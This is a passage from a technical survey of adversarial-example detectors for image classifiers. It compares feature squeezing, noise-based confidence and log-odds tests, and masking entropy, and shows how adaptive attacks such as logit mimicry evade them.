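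The three untargeted attacks, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, had the lowest detection rates on CIFAR-10, and also on ImageNet with the best single squeezer, a 2 × 2 median filter. An untargeted attack can move the picture towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, perhaps one that resembles the true class, and squeezing may then change the prediction less. Gao (2020), in *Improved Detection of Adversarial Images Using Deep Neural Networks*, tried to improve detection of FGSM and BIM images on ImageNet by comparing the five highest confidences before and after a different noise filter. The detector caught 66% of the FGSM images and 68% of the BIM images, but Gao doesn't report how many clean images it flagged.

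Feature squeezing's threshold is 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.14 on CIFAR-10. A fall in the predicted class's probability from 99.99% to 99.84% is enough to exceed the MNIST threshold. With two classes, a score as high as 1.14 would always mean a changed label, because the predicted class must have lost at least 57 percentage points. With ten classes, a confident prediction can lose that much and keep its label only if the lost probability is spread over several other classes. So the CIFAR-10 version works much like a check for label changes that ignores narrow ones, and it makes little use of smaller movements in confidence.

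### Evading feature squeezing

A simpler version of the detector compared only the original and the smoothed picture. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), by the same three researchers, reported that feature squeezing detected Carlini–Wagner attacks with 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. These attacks were oblivious to the detector. Within weeks, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) presented an attack designed for it.

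Median smoothing was easy to attack because the attackers could include the filter in the network and run an ordinary optimisation on the combined system. Rounding is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The attackers therefore searched for adversarial examples on the network without rounding, checked after each step whether the network also mislabelled the rounded picture, and restarted from several random points.

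Against the full detector, they ran the original and smoothed versions side by side and followed the gradients of both. They left rounding out of the gradients but included it when they computed the score. They kept only images that had a wrong label and a low enough score. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. The table shows the average L2 size of the perturbations.

| What the attack had to fool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
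|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Classifier after 2 × 2 median smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Classifier after rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, fooling the full detector took a smaller perturbation than fooling the rounded classifier alone. An image that passes the full detector with a low score will usually fool the rounded classifier too, so the attack on the rounded classifier probably did not find the smallest perturbations.

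The CIFAR-10 result is more damaging. The attacked images scored 0.168 on average, compared with 0.225 for clean images, so a threshold low enough to catch a typical attacked image would flag many clean ones. The perturbation was also small, with a root-mean-square change of about three brightness levels out of 255.

On MNIST, He, Wei and colleagues aimed for a score below 0.3076, then the best published threshold, and reached an average of 0.209. The later threshold of 0.0029 is about a hundred times lower and would catch a typical image from this attack. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger attack could get below it. Xu and colleagues also argue that larger perturbations may make a picture unrecognisable. This is somewhat plausible on MNIST, where the root-mean-square change was 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 1. But people could still easily read He, Li and Song's OptMargin digits, which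 had a similar change of 0.158.

The attacker may not need to design an attack for the detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that standard attacks with stronger settings readily evade the combined detector with minimal visual distortion.

### Following the original label's confidence

Feature squeezing adds up changes across all the classes, but Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, look only at the class the classifier originally predicted. They borrow the idea from metamorphic testing, a way of testing software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should barely affect the output, and treats a large effect as a sign of a fault.

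The classifier sorts photographs into fifteen classes, such as submarines, lifeboats and airliners. The detector records the predicted label and its confidence, rotates the picture by 0.5°, and records the new probability of the same label. It repeats this for sixty angles in steps of 0.5°. Three other versions of the test shear, shrink or shift the picture instead. In one example, a rotation of 0.5° lowered an attacked picture's "submarine" probability from about 73% to 13% and changed the label to "carrier ship".

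For each angle, Mekala and colleagues set a cutoff at the average change for clean pictures plus 1.5 standard deviations. At 0.5°, the average change for clean pictures was 0.48 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.12, so the cutoff was 3.7 points. The average change for attacked pictures was 32.9 points. The detector flags a picture if the change exceeds the cutoff at any of the sixty angles.

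| Transformation | Attacked pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 3% |
| Shrinking | 85.3% | 0% |
| Shear | 90% | 0% |
| Shift | 93.7% | 0% |

It is surprising that three of the tests raised no false alarms, because each clean picture has sixty chances to exceed a cutoff and large changes occur. Under the smallest shift, one clean picture in the initial measurements changed by 74.8 points, above the cutoff of 11.4. The rates for attacked pictures come from a single oblivious attack, FGSM with an ε of 0.01. Mekala and colleagues left the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool to later work and didn't test an attacker who knew about the rotations.

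### Three measures of the same fall

The metamorphic test subtracts one probability from another, so a fall of 15 percentage points counts the same wherever it starts. Suppose a classifier with two classes labels two pictures "cat". A mild blur lowers the cat probability from 0.99 to 0.84 for one picture and from 0.70 to 0.55 for the other, and neither label changes. If p is the probability before the blur and q the probability after it, three measures of the fall give the following results.

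| Measure | Formula | 0.99 to 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | p − q | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Relative drop | (p − q)/p | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Log-odds drop | log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)] | 2.94 | 0.65 |

The absolute drop is the same for both pictures, and so is the feature squeezing score, at 0.30. The picture that started at 0.70 looks more suspicious by relative drop. The one that started at 0.99 looks far more suspicious by log-odds, because its odds of cat against dog fell from 99:1 to about 5:1, while the other's fell only from 2.3:1 to 1.2:1.

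The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the original confidence, so it is at most twice as large when that confidence is above 50% and almost the same when it is near 100%. Both drops are small when the margin falls a lot but the prediction stays near-certain. For example, a fall in the margin from 20 to 5 is a relative drop of only 0.007.

Which measure works best depends on how clean pictures respond to the probe. Suppose noise typically lowers a clean picture's log-odds by 1, whatever its confidence. A picture at 99% would fall to 97.3%, a relative drop of 0.017, and one at 70% would fall to 46%, a relative drop of 0.34. A single threshold on the relative drop would then raise most of its false alarms on pictures that the classifier was already unsure about. A threshold on the log-odds drop would avoid this, since that drop would be 1 for both pictures. But if noise moves the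 logits of confident pictures more, a single threshold on the log-odds drop would flag too many confident pictures. A defender can find out which measure works better by computing both on clean pictures.

The relative drop is simpler to use with many classes because it needs only the predicted class's probability. A log-odds measure also needs a second class for comparison, and some detectors run a separate test for each pair of classes.

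### Relative confidence change under noise

Huang and colleagues based a detector on the relative drop. For an input x with predicted class c, they add Gaussian noise η to the pixels and compute

r = [F_c(x) − F_c(x + η)] / F_c(x)

where F_c is the score that the classifier gives class c. With probabilities, r is 0 if the noise has no effect, approaches 1 if the class loses nearly all its probability, and is negative if the noise makes the class more probable. The full procedure has four steps.

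1. Classify the input and record the predicted class and its score.
2. Classify m noisy copies, each with fresh noise of standard deviation σ, and compute r for each.
3. Summarise the m values by 17 quantiles: the 10th percentile, the 15th, and so on up to the 90th.
4. Give the 17 numbers to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, and raise an alarm if its output exceeds a threshold.

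The quantiles keep information that an average would lose. Suppose 40 of 50 copies of one picture have an r of 0.02 and the other ten have 0.95, because the noise carried them over a decision boundary. Every copy of a second picture has an r of about 0.21. Both pictures average about 0.21, but the upper quantiles are 0.95 for the first and 0.21 for the second. The SVM learns to recognize suspicious patterns by training on both clean and attacked pictures, so the defender has to generate attacks to train it.

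The defender can also use noise augmentation, which means adding similar noise to the classifier's training pictures so that clean inputs keep their confidence under the detector's noise. A given fall in confidence is then a stronger sign of an attack.

### How large a perturbation the detector should notice

Huang and colleagues use the flat-boundary model from the previous section to choose m and σ. They assume the boundary passes through the clean picture at right angles to the attacker's perturbation δ, so the attacked picture lies a distance ‖δ‖ past it. This is the hardest case for the detector because the attacked picture is as far from the boundary as it can be. A real boundary lies somewhere between the clean and attacked pictures, and tilting it also brings it closer to the attacked one.

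The chance that one noisy copy crosses back is then Φ(−‖δ‖/σ). They ask for this chance to be at least 1/m, so that on average at least one of the m copies crosses. The chance that one or more copies cross is then at least

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵐ ≥ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

Setting Φ(−‖δ‖/σ) equal to 1/m gives the largest perturbation that meets this requirement:

‖δ‖ = κσ, where κ = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/m)

For m = 50, κ is the 98th percentile of the standard Gaussian distribution, or 2.05. With σ = 0.05, the limit is therefore an L2 distance of about 0.10. Using 1,000 copies would raise κ only to 3.09 and the limit to 0.15. Doubling σ would double the limit, but stronger noise also disturbs clean pictures more. Making the classifier robust to a σ of 0.05 already lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 1% to 3%.

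On CIFAR-10, detection stayed high for perturbations up to about 0.10 and then fell steadily, which Huang and colleagues take as confirmation of the theory. Their other results track perturbation size less closely. The detector caught 98.7% of Carlini–Wagner images, which had an average perturbation of 0.29, but only 77.2% of FGSM images with a perturbation of 0.05. The Carlini–Wagner attack can stop just past the boundary, so the noise may have to cover a much smaller distance than the whole perturbation.

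The theory also counts copies that cross the boundary, but a single crossing would leave the 17 numbers given to the SVM almost unchanged. At the limit, about one copy in 50 crosses, and the highest quantile among those numbers is the 90th percentile, which the few largest values of r do not affect. The detector probably relies on smaller falls in confidence across many copies, which a continuous score captures and a count of changed labels would miss.

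### Results against oblivious attacks

The table compares the AUROC of this detector, without noise augmentation, with that of feature squeezing.

| Attack | MNIST, squeezing | MNIST, relative change | CIFAR-10, squeezing | CIFAR-10, relative change | ImageNet, squeezing | ImageNet, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.897 | 0.928 | 0.461 | 0.919 |
| DeepFool | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.898 | 0.984 | 0.898 | 0.910 |
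| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.827 | 0.869 |

The two methods are about equal on MNIST, and relative confidence change does better on the other datasets. The detectors differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the relative drop is a better measure than the L1 distance. Huang and colleagues trained their SVM on examples of the attack and ran the classifier on many noisy copies of each input. Feature squeezing used a threshold and one copy of each input, made by a single squeezer. A fair test of the two measures would apply both formulas to the same noisy copies.

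Noise augmentation accounts for much of the detector's success at a low false positive rate. While flagging 5% of clean images, the detector caught 98.7% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 with noise augmentation and 77.1% without it. An operator who can't retrain the classifier should expect a detection rate closer to 77.1%.

The detector also worked on some attacks it hadn't seen in training. When Huang and colleagues trained it on BIM, it caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks. They also used two other networks to make the attacks and trained the detector on FGSM. It caught at least 96% of every kind except JSMA, where it caught 79% of the attacks made with one network and 52% of those made with the other. Feature squeezing caught between 36% and 57% of the same attacks, but it used thresholds from its original paper, which may not have suited this classifier.

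### The claim of robustness

Huang and colleagues describe their detector as resilient to an attacker who knows how it works, and they support this with four tests. One increased the size of the perturbation and produced the decline beyond 0.10 described earlier. Another raised the average confidence of the Carlini–Wagner images from 0.73 to 0.97, and the BIM-trained detector's true positive rate fell from 95% to 83.7%. The loss is moderate, but this attack raised confidence only on the attacked image itself and was not designed to keep it high on noisy copies.

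In the third test, they averaged the attack's gradients over noisy copies of the image, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). This should produce images that stay misclassified when noise is added. They conclude from a rise in detection that EOT was ineffective, but their figures show a rise in only one of four comparisons.

| Attack | Dataset | Caught without EOT | Caught with EOT |
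|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | MNIST | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| BIM | CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| DeepFool | MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 94.4% |

The BIM attack on CIFAR-10 also had a very small L-infinity limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image and roughly a thirtieth of the usual test limit of 8/255. Changes this small can fool the classifier only on images that are already near a decision boundary, and can't push them far past it. Huang and colleagues kept only the successful attacks, so this test covers the images on which a noise-based detector should do best.

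The fourth test comes closest to a proper adaptive attack. It added a penalty for detection to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

minimise ‖δ‖ + α · J_F(x + δ) + β · J_D(x + δ)

Here J_F is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, J_D is low when the detector accepts the image, and α and β are weights. The attack started from a finished Carlini–Wagner image and then optimized it to lower all three terms together. The detector still caught 95.6% of the resulting images.

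To minimise J_D, the attacker needs to know how it changes with each pixel. Huang and colleagues estimated this numerically by making one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the two values of J_D. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one step of the attack takes 1,568 runs of the detector, or about 80,000 forward passes if each run uses 50 noisy copies. They tried this attack only on MNIST because it requires so much computation.

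The estimates were also mostly noise. Because the detector draws fresh random copies each time, J_D varied by about 0.018 even for the same image. If the two pixel values are 0.0002 apart, that variation alone produces an apparent slope of about 90. Huang and colleagues say that the randomness and the quantiles obscure the gradient, a problem that has made other defences look stronger than they were. Their result therefore shows that this search failed, but not that undetected adversarial examples are rare or hard to make.

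An attacker could get much better gradients by drawing the 50 noise patterns once and reusing them, which would remove the random variation. Each r would then be a differentiable function of the image, and each quantile would be one of the r values or a blend of two neighbouring ones. Selecting a value this way doesn't make the gradient zero, as rounding does. The SVM's output is smooth too, so the attacker could compute the whole gradient by backpropagation, using roughly 50 forward and backward passes per step. The attacker would need to change the patterns occasionally, or use more of them, to avoid fitting the attack to one set.

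OptMargin, the attack that optimises 20 shifted copies together, suggests that this could succeed, because its images kept their wrong label under noise that the attacker hadn't seen. The wrong label may score only slightly higher than the others on each copy, so this detector might still detect a fall in confidence. The attacker could then require a larger lead on every copy, but this would probably need a larger perturbation.

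Another reason to doubt Huang and colleagues' detector comes from Kalita and Singh (2026), whose combined score was worse than guessing against the stronger PGD attacks when noise was the only probe. It failed because the attacked images were usually more stable than clean ones. Kalita and Singh used faint noise and no trained SVM, so they didn't directly test Huang and colleagues' detector. An SVM could learn to treat unusual stability as suspicious, but only if its training set included such attacks.

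### Entropy under a sliding mask

A recent detector covers parts of the picture instead of adding noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and run the classifier at each position. Their score, sliding-mask confidence entropy, is the average entropy of the resulting predictions:

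H = (1/n) Σᵢ (−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of mask positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j when the mask is at position i. The score is near 0 if every prediction is almost certain, and log₂ K if all K classes are always equally likely. By default, the detector flags an image if the score exceeds 0.1.

Li and colleagues present the score as measuring how much confidence fluctuates, but the formula doesn't compare predictions. With two classes, a clean picture that the classifier labels with 70% confidence at every mask position scores 0.88, although the prediction never changes. A picture labeled "cat" at half the positions and "dog" at the other half, always with 99% confidence, scores only 0.08, and the detector accepts it. The score therefore detects uncertainty under masking and can miss changes from one confident label to another. Subtracting the unmasked picture's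 entropy would measure change more directly but would still miss the switch from "cat" to "dog".

They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a 96% accurate classifier. The table gives results for a 7 × 7 pixel mask. The clean-image column follows from their reported precision and recall, because each test used equal numbers of attacked and clean images.

| Attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Overall accuracy |
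|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Like a confidence threshold, the detector does well against low-confidence attacks such as JSMA and DeepFool and badly against BIM and PGD. The reported results are optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result, whereas an operator has to choose one threshold without knowing the attack. With the default threshold of 0.1, accuracy was above 75% for most of the attacks but only a little above 60% for BIM.

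The result also depends heavily on the classifier. With a network of the same design that was 80.8% accurate, the detector's accuracy ranged from 52% to 78% across ten attacks. Li and colleagues explain that a weaker network is less confident on clean images too, so the clean and adversarial groups overlap more.

They claim to be the first to show that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to covering part of the image, but Yang and colleagues' 2019 detector already measured how blanking out single pixels affected the prediction. They compare their detector only with three forms of adversarial training, which resisted about 47% of PGD attacks, while the detector reached 76%. These percentages measure success at different tasks, since an adversarially trained network must label an attacked image correctly, while the detector only has to tell attacked images from clean ones, where guessing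 already gives 50%. The attacks in these tests were oblivious to the detector. An attacker who knew about the mask could include the masked copies in the optimisation, as He, Wei and colleagues did with the smoothed copy in feature squeezing.

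## Testing how log-odds move under noise

Roth and colleagues designed a test that measures how noise changes the log-odds between the predicted class and each of the others, and compares each change with what is normal for clean images. This shows which class gains when a prediction weakens, which a fall in confidence alone doesn't show. If an attacker has altered a cat picture so that it is classified as "dog", noise should move the scores back towards "cat" in particular, and the test can detect this even when the label stays the same.

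### The test step by step

The log-odds of a rival class b against the predicted class a, written L(x) = z_b(x) − z_a(x), start out negative. The defender carries out the first three steps in advance, on clean training images, and the other four on each received input.

1. Add random noise η to each clean image and record the change in log-odds, L(x + η) − L(x), for every rival class.
2. For each pair of predicted class and rival, calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these changes.
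3. Choose a threshold τ for each pair.
4. Classify the received input and record its log-odds for every rival.
5. Classify many noisy copies and average the change in each log-odds.
6. Standardise each average: s = (average change − μ) / σ.
7. Raise an alarm if s reaches its threshold τ for any rival.

The test standardises changes in log-odds for each pair of classes because some classes are easier to confuse than others. Noise may routinely move cats closer to dogs but hardly ever closer to trucks, so the same change can be ordinary for one pair and suspicious for another. Roth and colleagues expect the log-odds to rise slightly even for clean images, since noise makes the classifier less certain. Each ordered pair has its own mean, standard deviation and threshold, and there are 90 such pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

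Roth and colleagues describe the test as independent of the attack. This is true of the means and deviations, but they chose the thresholds on a held-out set that included attacked images, to maximize the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each combination. They tested the image separately with each noise source and took the majority result. The full version therefore needs thousands of forward passes per image. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) consider it unsuitable when prediction time matters. Roth and colleagues report that using only the best noise source and fewer copies made the test about ten times faster without a large drop in performance.

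### An alarm without a changed label

Suppose a classifier labels an attacked cat picture "dog". The table follows the log-odds of the two other classes against "dog", with made-up values.

| Rival | Before noise | Average under noise | Change | Clean mean | Clean deviation | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −3.0 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Fox | −5.0 | −4.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

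With a threshold of 2.5 for both rivals, the detector raises an alarm because of the cat score. If the cat log-odds are between −2.0 and −0.4 on all the noisy copies, and those for fox are much lower, every copy keeps the label "dog" and a label-flip check raises no alarm. At the average log-odds, the probability of "dog" falls from 95% to 76%, a relative drop of about 0.2, which may or may not be unusual for a picture of this kind. The log-odds test compares the change with the normal range for this pair of classes. If noise typically moved clean dogs towards "cat" by 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same change of 1.8 would give a standardised value of only 1.0 and no alarm.

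The detector also uses these numbers to estimate what the picture originally showed. It subtracts each class's threshold from its standardised change, which gives 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 for cat and 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.0 for fox. The predicted class gets 0 by definition. The class with the highest result becomes the corrected label, here "cat", even though "cat" wasn't the top class on any noisy copy. If every other class is below zero, the detector keeps the original label. When the detector wrongly flags a clean image, it therefore also replaces that image's label.

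Roth and colleagues got better corrections by using a separate small logistic regression classifier for each predicted class, with all the standardised changes as input. This helps when several rival classes are far above their thresholds. Training the classifiers requires attacked images, which the team generated with PGD.

### Why noise should favour the true class

The classifier's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features. The log-odds of cat against dog therefore depend only on the features' position along one direction, the difference between the two classes' weights. The most efficient way to change the prediction from cat to dog is to push the features along that direction. An attacker can't set the features directly, so they have to find pixel changes that move the features that way.

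Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks find pixel changes that overfit to the exact image. Adding noise disrupts these changes, so they lose some of their effect and the image's features move back towards the true class. A clean image has no such changes to disrupt, so noise should move its features in no particular direction.

Several measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. A PGD perturbation moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size did. When Roth and colleagues added noise to the attacked image, its features moved along the line between the wrong class and the true one, significantly further than a clean image's features moved towards any class. The true class's probability also rose faster than any other class's. But it never became the highest, so classifying a noisy copy doesn't generally restore the right label.

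Attacked images were slightly further from a decision boundary than clean images, at an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. In the flat-boundary model from earlier, a label-flip check works only if clean images are further away, so it would have no advantage here, and detection has to rely on the direction in which the log-odds move.

Roth and colleagues plotted the true class's average probability on planes through the clean and attacked images. One axis of each plane followed the perturbation, and the other followed a random direction at right angles to it. The wrong class occupied a cone around the line of attack, which they call an "adversarial cone", with the true class on either side. Random noise mostly pushes an image sideways, towards the walls of the cone. The plots average over many directions and show images from standard attacks, so they are evidence about where those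 attacks stop. An attacker with a different objective might stop somewhere else.

Later measurements only partly support the idea that attacked images are fragile. Bhusal and colleagues added up the absolute changes in all the logits under noise. On MNIST, the total was larger for attacked images than for clean ones, as the hypothesis predicts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was larger for clean images, and smallest for the most heavily perturbed attacked images. The researchers explain that these images lie far from any decision boundary, where noise has little effect. Part of the difference between datasets may come from the noise strength, because they chose the one that worked best for each dataset. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixel range on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10.

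The two sets of results can both be right, because a sum of absolute changes ignores direction. An attacked image could move less overall but more consistently towards one class. Still, a defender can't assume that attacked images will always respond more strongly to noise.

### Results against standard attacks

Roth and colleagues attacked each network with PGD, using the smallest L-infinity budget at which nearly every attack succeeded. This was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The attacks in this table were not designed to evade the detector.

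| Network | Dataset | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Seven-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Four-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The detection rate was nearly the same whether PGD took 10 steps or 1,000. Correcting the WideResNet's predicted labels raised its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 96.2% to 96.0%.

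On the seven-layer network, the test also caught 96.1% of L2 PGD attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. The corrections transferred less well to Carlini–Wagner images, giving only 77.9% of them the right label. Feature squeezing, by contrast, did better on CIFAR-10 against Carlini–Wagner attacks than against iterative L-infinity ones, though it was tested on a different network.

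### An informed attack that kept the wrong objective

Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. The attack combined PGD with expectation over transformation, averaging the loss over 100 copies of the input with the same kind of noise that the detector used. It worked better than the other approaches they tried, including taking gradients through the test itself.

| Network | Informed attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Attacked images with correct final label |
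|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 71.4% | 4.5% | 56.0% |
| Seven-layer network | 75.5% | 2.8% | 56.6% |
| Four-layer network | 81.3% | 4.1% | 56.5% |

The paper's introduction states that even an informed adversary "cannot evade our detector", but more than a quarter of the attacks on the WideResNet did. The fall in detection rate from 99.1% to 71.4% understates the damage, because the thresholds in this test allowed a false positive rate of up to 5%, compared with 1% before. The corrected accuracy of 56.0% is about the same as the 55.2% that an adversarially trained WideResNet reached under ordinary PGD, although that network was less accurate on clean images (87.3% compared with 91.7%).

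In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain why this attack wasn't stronger. They split the average change in log-odds into two parts:

average change = (average log-odds of b against a under noise) + (lead of a over b without noise)

The first part is large if noise tends to change the prediction to b, and the second is large if the classifier starts out unusually confident in a. An attacked image passes the test when the sum is small for every rival class. The table shows how different images labelled "dog" might score against "cat", using made-up values and the clean mean of 0.2 and deviation of 0.4 from the earlier example.

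| Image labelled "dog" | Cat log-odds under noise | Dog's lead without noise | Change | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dog | −2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Minimum-size attack | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| PGD | −4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| PGD averaged over noise | −7.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags all three attacks. The minimum-size attack gives the wrong label only a small lead, which disappears under noise. Ordinary PGD gives the wrong label an excessive lead, which noise reduces without changing the label. Informed attackers average over noise, which makes the wrong label even more stable. But nothing in their loss discourages an abnormal lead, so their images still have the overconfidence that PGD normally produces and can remain easy to detect.

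### Matching the logits of a real image

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues changed the objective. They picked a clean image x_t from a different class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match it:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

In the example, the attacker would stop raising the score for "dog" once its lead over "cat" reached 3.0, the same lead as for the real dog. An attacked image therefore need not have an unusual starting score.

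They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, the original code and a budget of 8/255. Although the attack ignored noise, it fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images with one noise source and 10% with ten. They then averaged the matching objective over noisy copies to make the logits also look like those of a real image under noise. The classifier still gave a wrong label every time, and the detector caught none of the images.

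This attack and the one Roth and colleagues tried both average a loss over noise, but they use different losses. Averaging handles the detector's randomness correctly, but it helps an attacker little if optimising the loss makes the image easier to detect.

The defence also gives the attacker few numbers to imitate. For CIFAR-10, the classifier in the correction step receives nine standardised changes, while the attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values. Roth and colleagues argued that this step would be hard to attack because its classifier is simple and receives only a few random numbers, but the attacker can imitate the averages of those numbers without predicting any particular noise draw.

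### Logit mimicry and retrained detectors

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently presented a very similar attack some months earlier. They first improved detection by replacing the fixed statistical test with a classifier trained to recognise attacked images from their logits. They then introduced the logit mimicry attack, which makes an attacked image's logits resemble those of clean images. Neither the statistical test nor the classifier caught more than 2.2% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

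That is lower than the 5% that a detector would catch by flagging images at random. This suggests that mimicry images tended to be more typical than clean images, since fewer of them reached the extreme values that trigger an alarm. A detector could in principle learn to recognise this difference, and when Hosseini and colleagues trained the detector on mimicry images, its detection rate rose to 62.7%.

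The retrained detector also relied on future attacks resembling those in its training set. Hosseini and colleagues broke this assumption by attacking the new detector directly, and detection fell to 1.7%. They then trained a detector iteratively against attackers who adapted to it. It caught 83.1% of attacks before the attacker adapted again but only 2.9% afterwards, so the extra training improved detection of attacks like those already seen but gave very little protection against new adaptations.

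### Whether logits can support detection at all

From these results, Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. A simple argument supports part of this conclusion. If an attacker can give wrongly labelled images exactly the same distribution of logits as clean images, with and without noise, then no detector that sees only those logits can do better than guessing, however it is trained. The original mimicry images didn't match clean ones exactly, since the new detector in the retraining experiment could separate many of them. Each adaptive attack then produced a match close enough to evade the detector it targeted.

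Other logit patterns can also depend on the attack's objective, even when they appear in almost every standard attack. In *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2023), successful PGD attacks significantly lowered the true class's logit in 99.69% of cases. The paper attributes this pattern to the greedy way in which attacks optimise their objective, and acknowledges that an attacker could avoid it by adding a penalty.

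The general conclusion, however, goes beyond the experiments, which used one network, one dataset (CIFAR-10) and an attacker who knew the classifier's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested the log-odds defence against attackers who lacked the weights. These attackers had between 1% and 100% of the training data, labelled it by querying the defended classifier, trained their own copy and attacked that. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the share of attacks that failed by an average of 19.3 percentage points. Mahmood and colleagues think flagging helps here because a flagged image comes back without a label, which leaves the attacker with less data for training the copy. On Fashion-MNIST, the average gain was only 2.32 points.

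Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out that adversarial training makes it hard to give an image the logits of a different class using only a small perturbation. Logit matching would therefore probably fail against a log-odds test on an adversarially trained classifier. They leave open how well the test would work on such a classifier and whether a different attack could defeat it.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a classifier that resists perturbations of a given size can be turned into a detector for perturbations twice as large. The detector uses only predicted labels, but it has to search the whole neighbourhood of an input for a changed label, which is far too slow in practice. It also rejects clean images that lie too close to a decision boundary. Predicted labels can therefore be enough for detection in theory,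 if the classifier is robust and the search is exhaustive, but the log-odds test used an ordinary classifier and random noise.

Tramèr used the link between detection and robust classification to check whether detectors' published results were plausible. The figures from Roth and colleagues imply that at least 66% of CIFAR-10 images are safe at 8/255, while the best classifiers were robust on 79% at 4/255. The log-odds test was therefore one of only two among fourteen defences whose claims did not exceed what the best classifiers could already do, but its claim was still wrong.

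Some newer detectors combine changes in the output with information from inside the network. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes one that applies up to six image transformations and looks for predictions that change unusually much relative to the network's internal features. An attacker would then have to control the features as well as the logits, which may be harder. But the defender loses the main convenience of the log-odds test, which is that it needs only the classifier's scores.

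## Attacks that take the detector into account

The log-odds test caught most of the adaptive attacks its designers tried, but later attackers with a better objective evaded it almost completely. An adaptive attacker therefore has to know how the detector works and also turn that knowledge into an objective that a search can minimise. A badly chosen objective can make a weak detector look strong.

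### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

The attacker needs an image x′ within the perturbation budget that gets a wrong label and a suspicion score below the detector's threshold. The simplest objective adds one term for each goal:

minimise L_C(x′) + λ · L_D(x′)

L_C falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and L_D falls as the suspicion score drops. If the weight λ is too small, the detector catches the image, and if it is too large, the image looks harmless because the classifier still labels it correctly. The best weight can vary between images.

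Carlini and Wagner found a way to avoid choosing a weight when the detector is itself a neural network. Suppose its output D(x) is positive for an alarm and negative otherwise. They treat "adversarial" as an extra class with the logit

z_alarm(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ zᵢ(x)

As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the highest logit overall exactly when the detector raises an alarm. If "dog" leads the ordinary classes with a logit of 3.5 and D is 0.2, the extra class's logit is 4.2, so the combined network outputs "adversarial". If D is −0.1, the extra class's logit is 3.15 and the output is "dog". An ordinary targeted attack that aims for "dog" on the combined network therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

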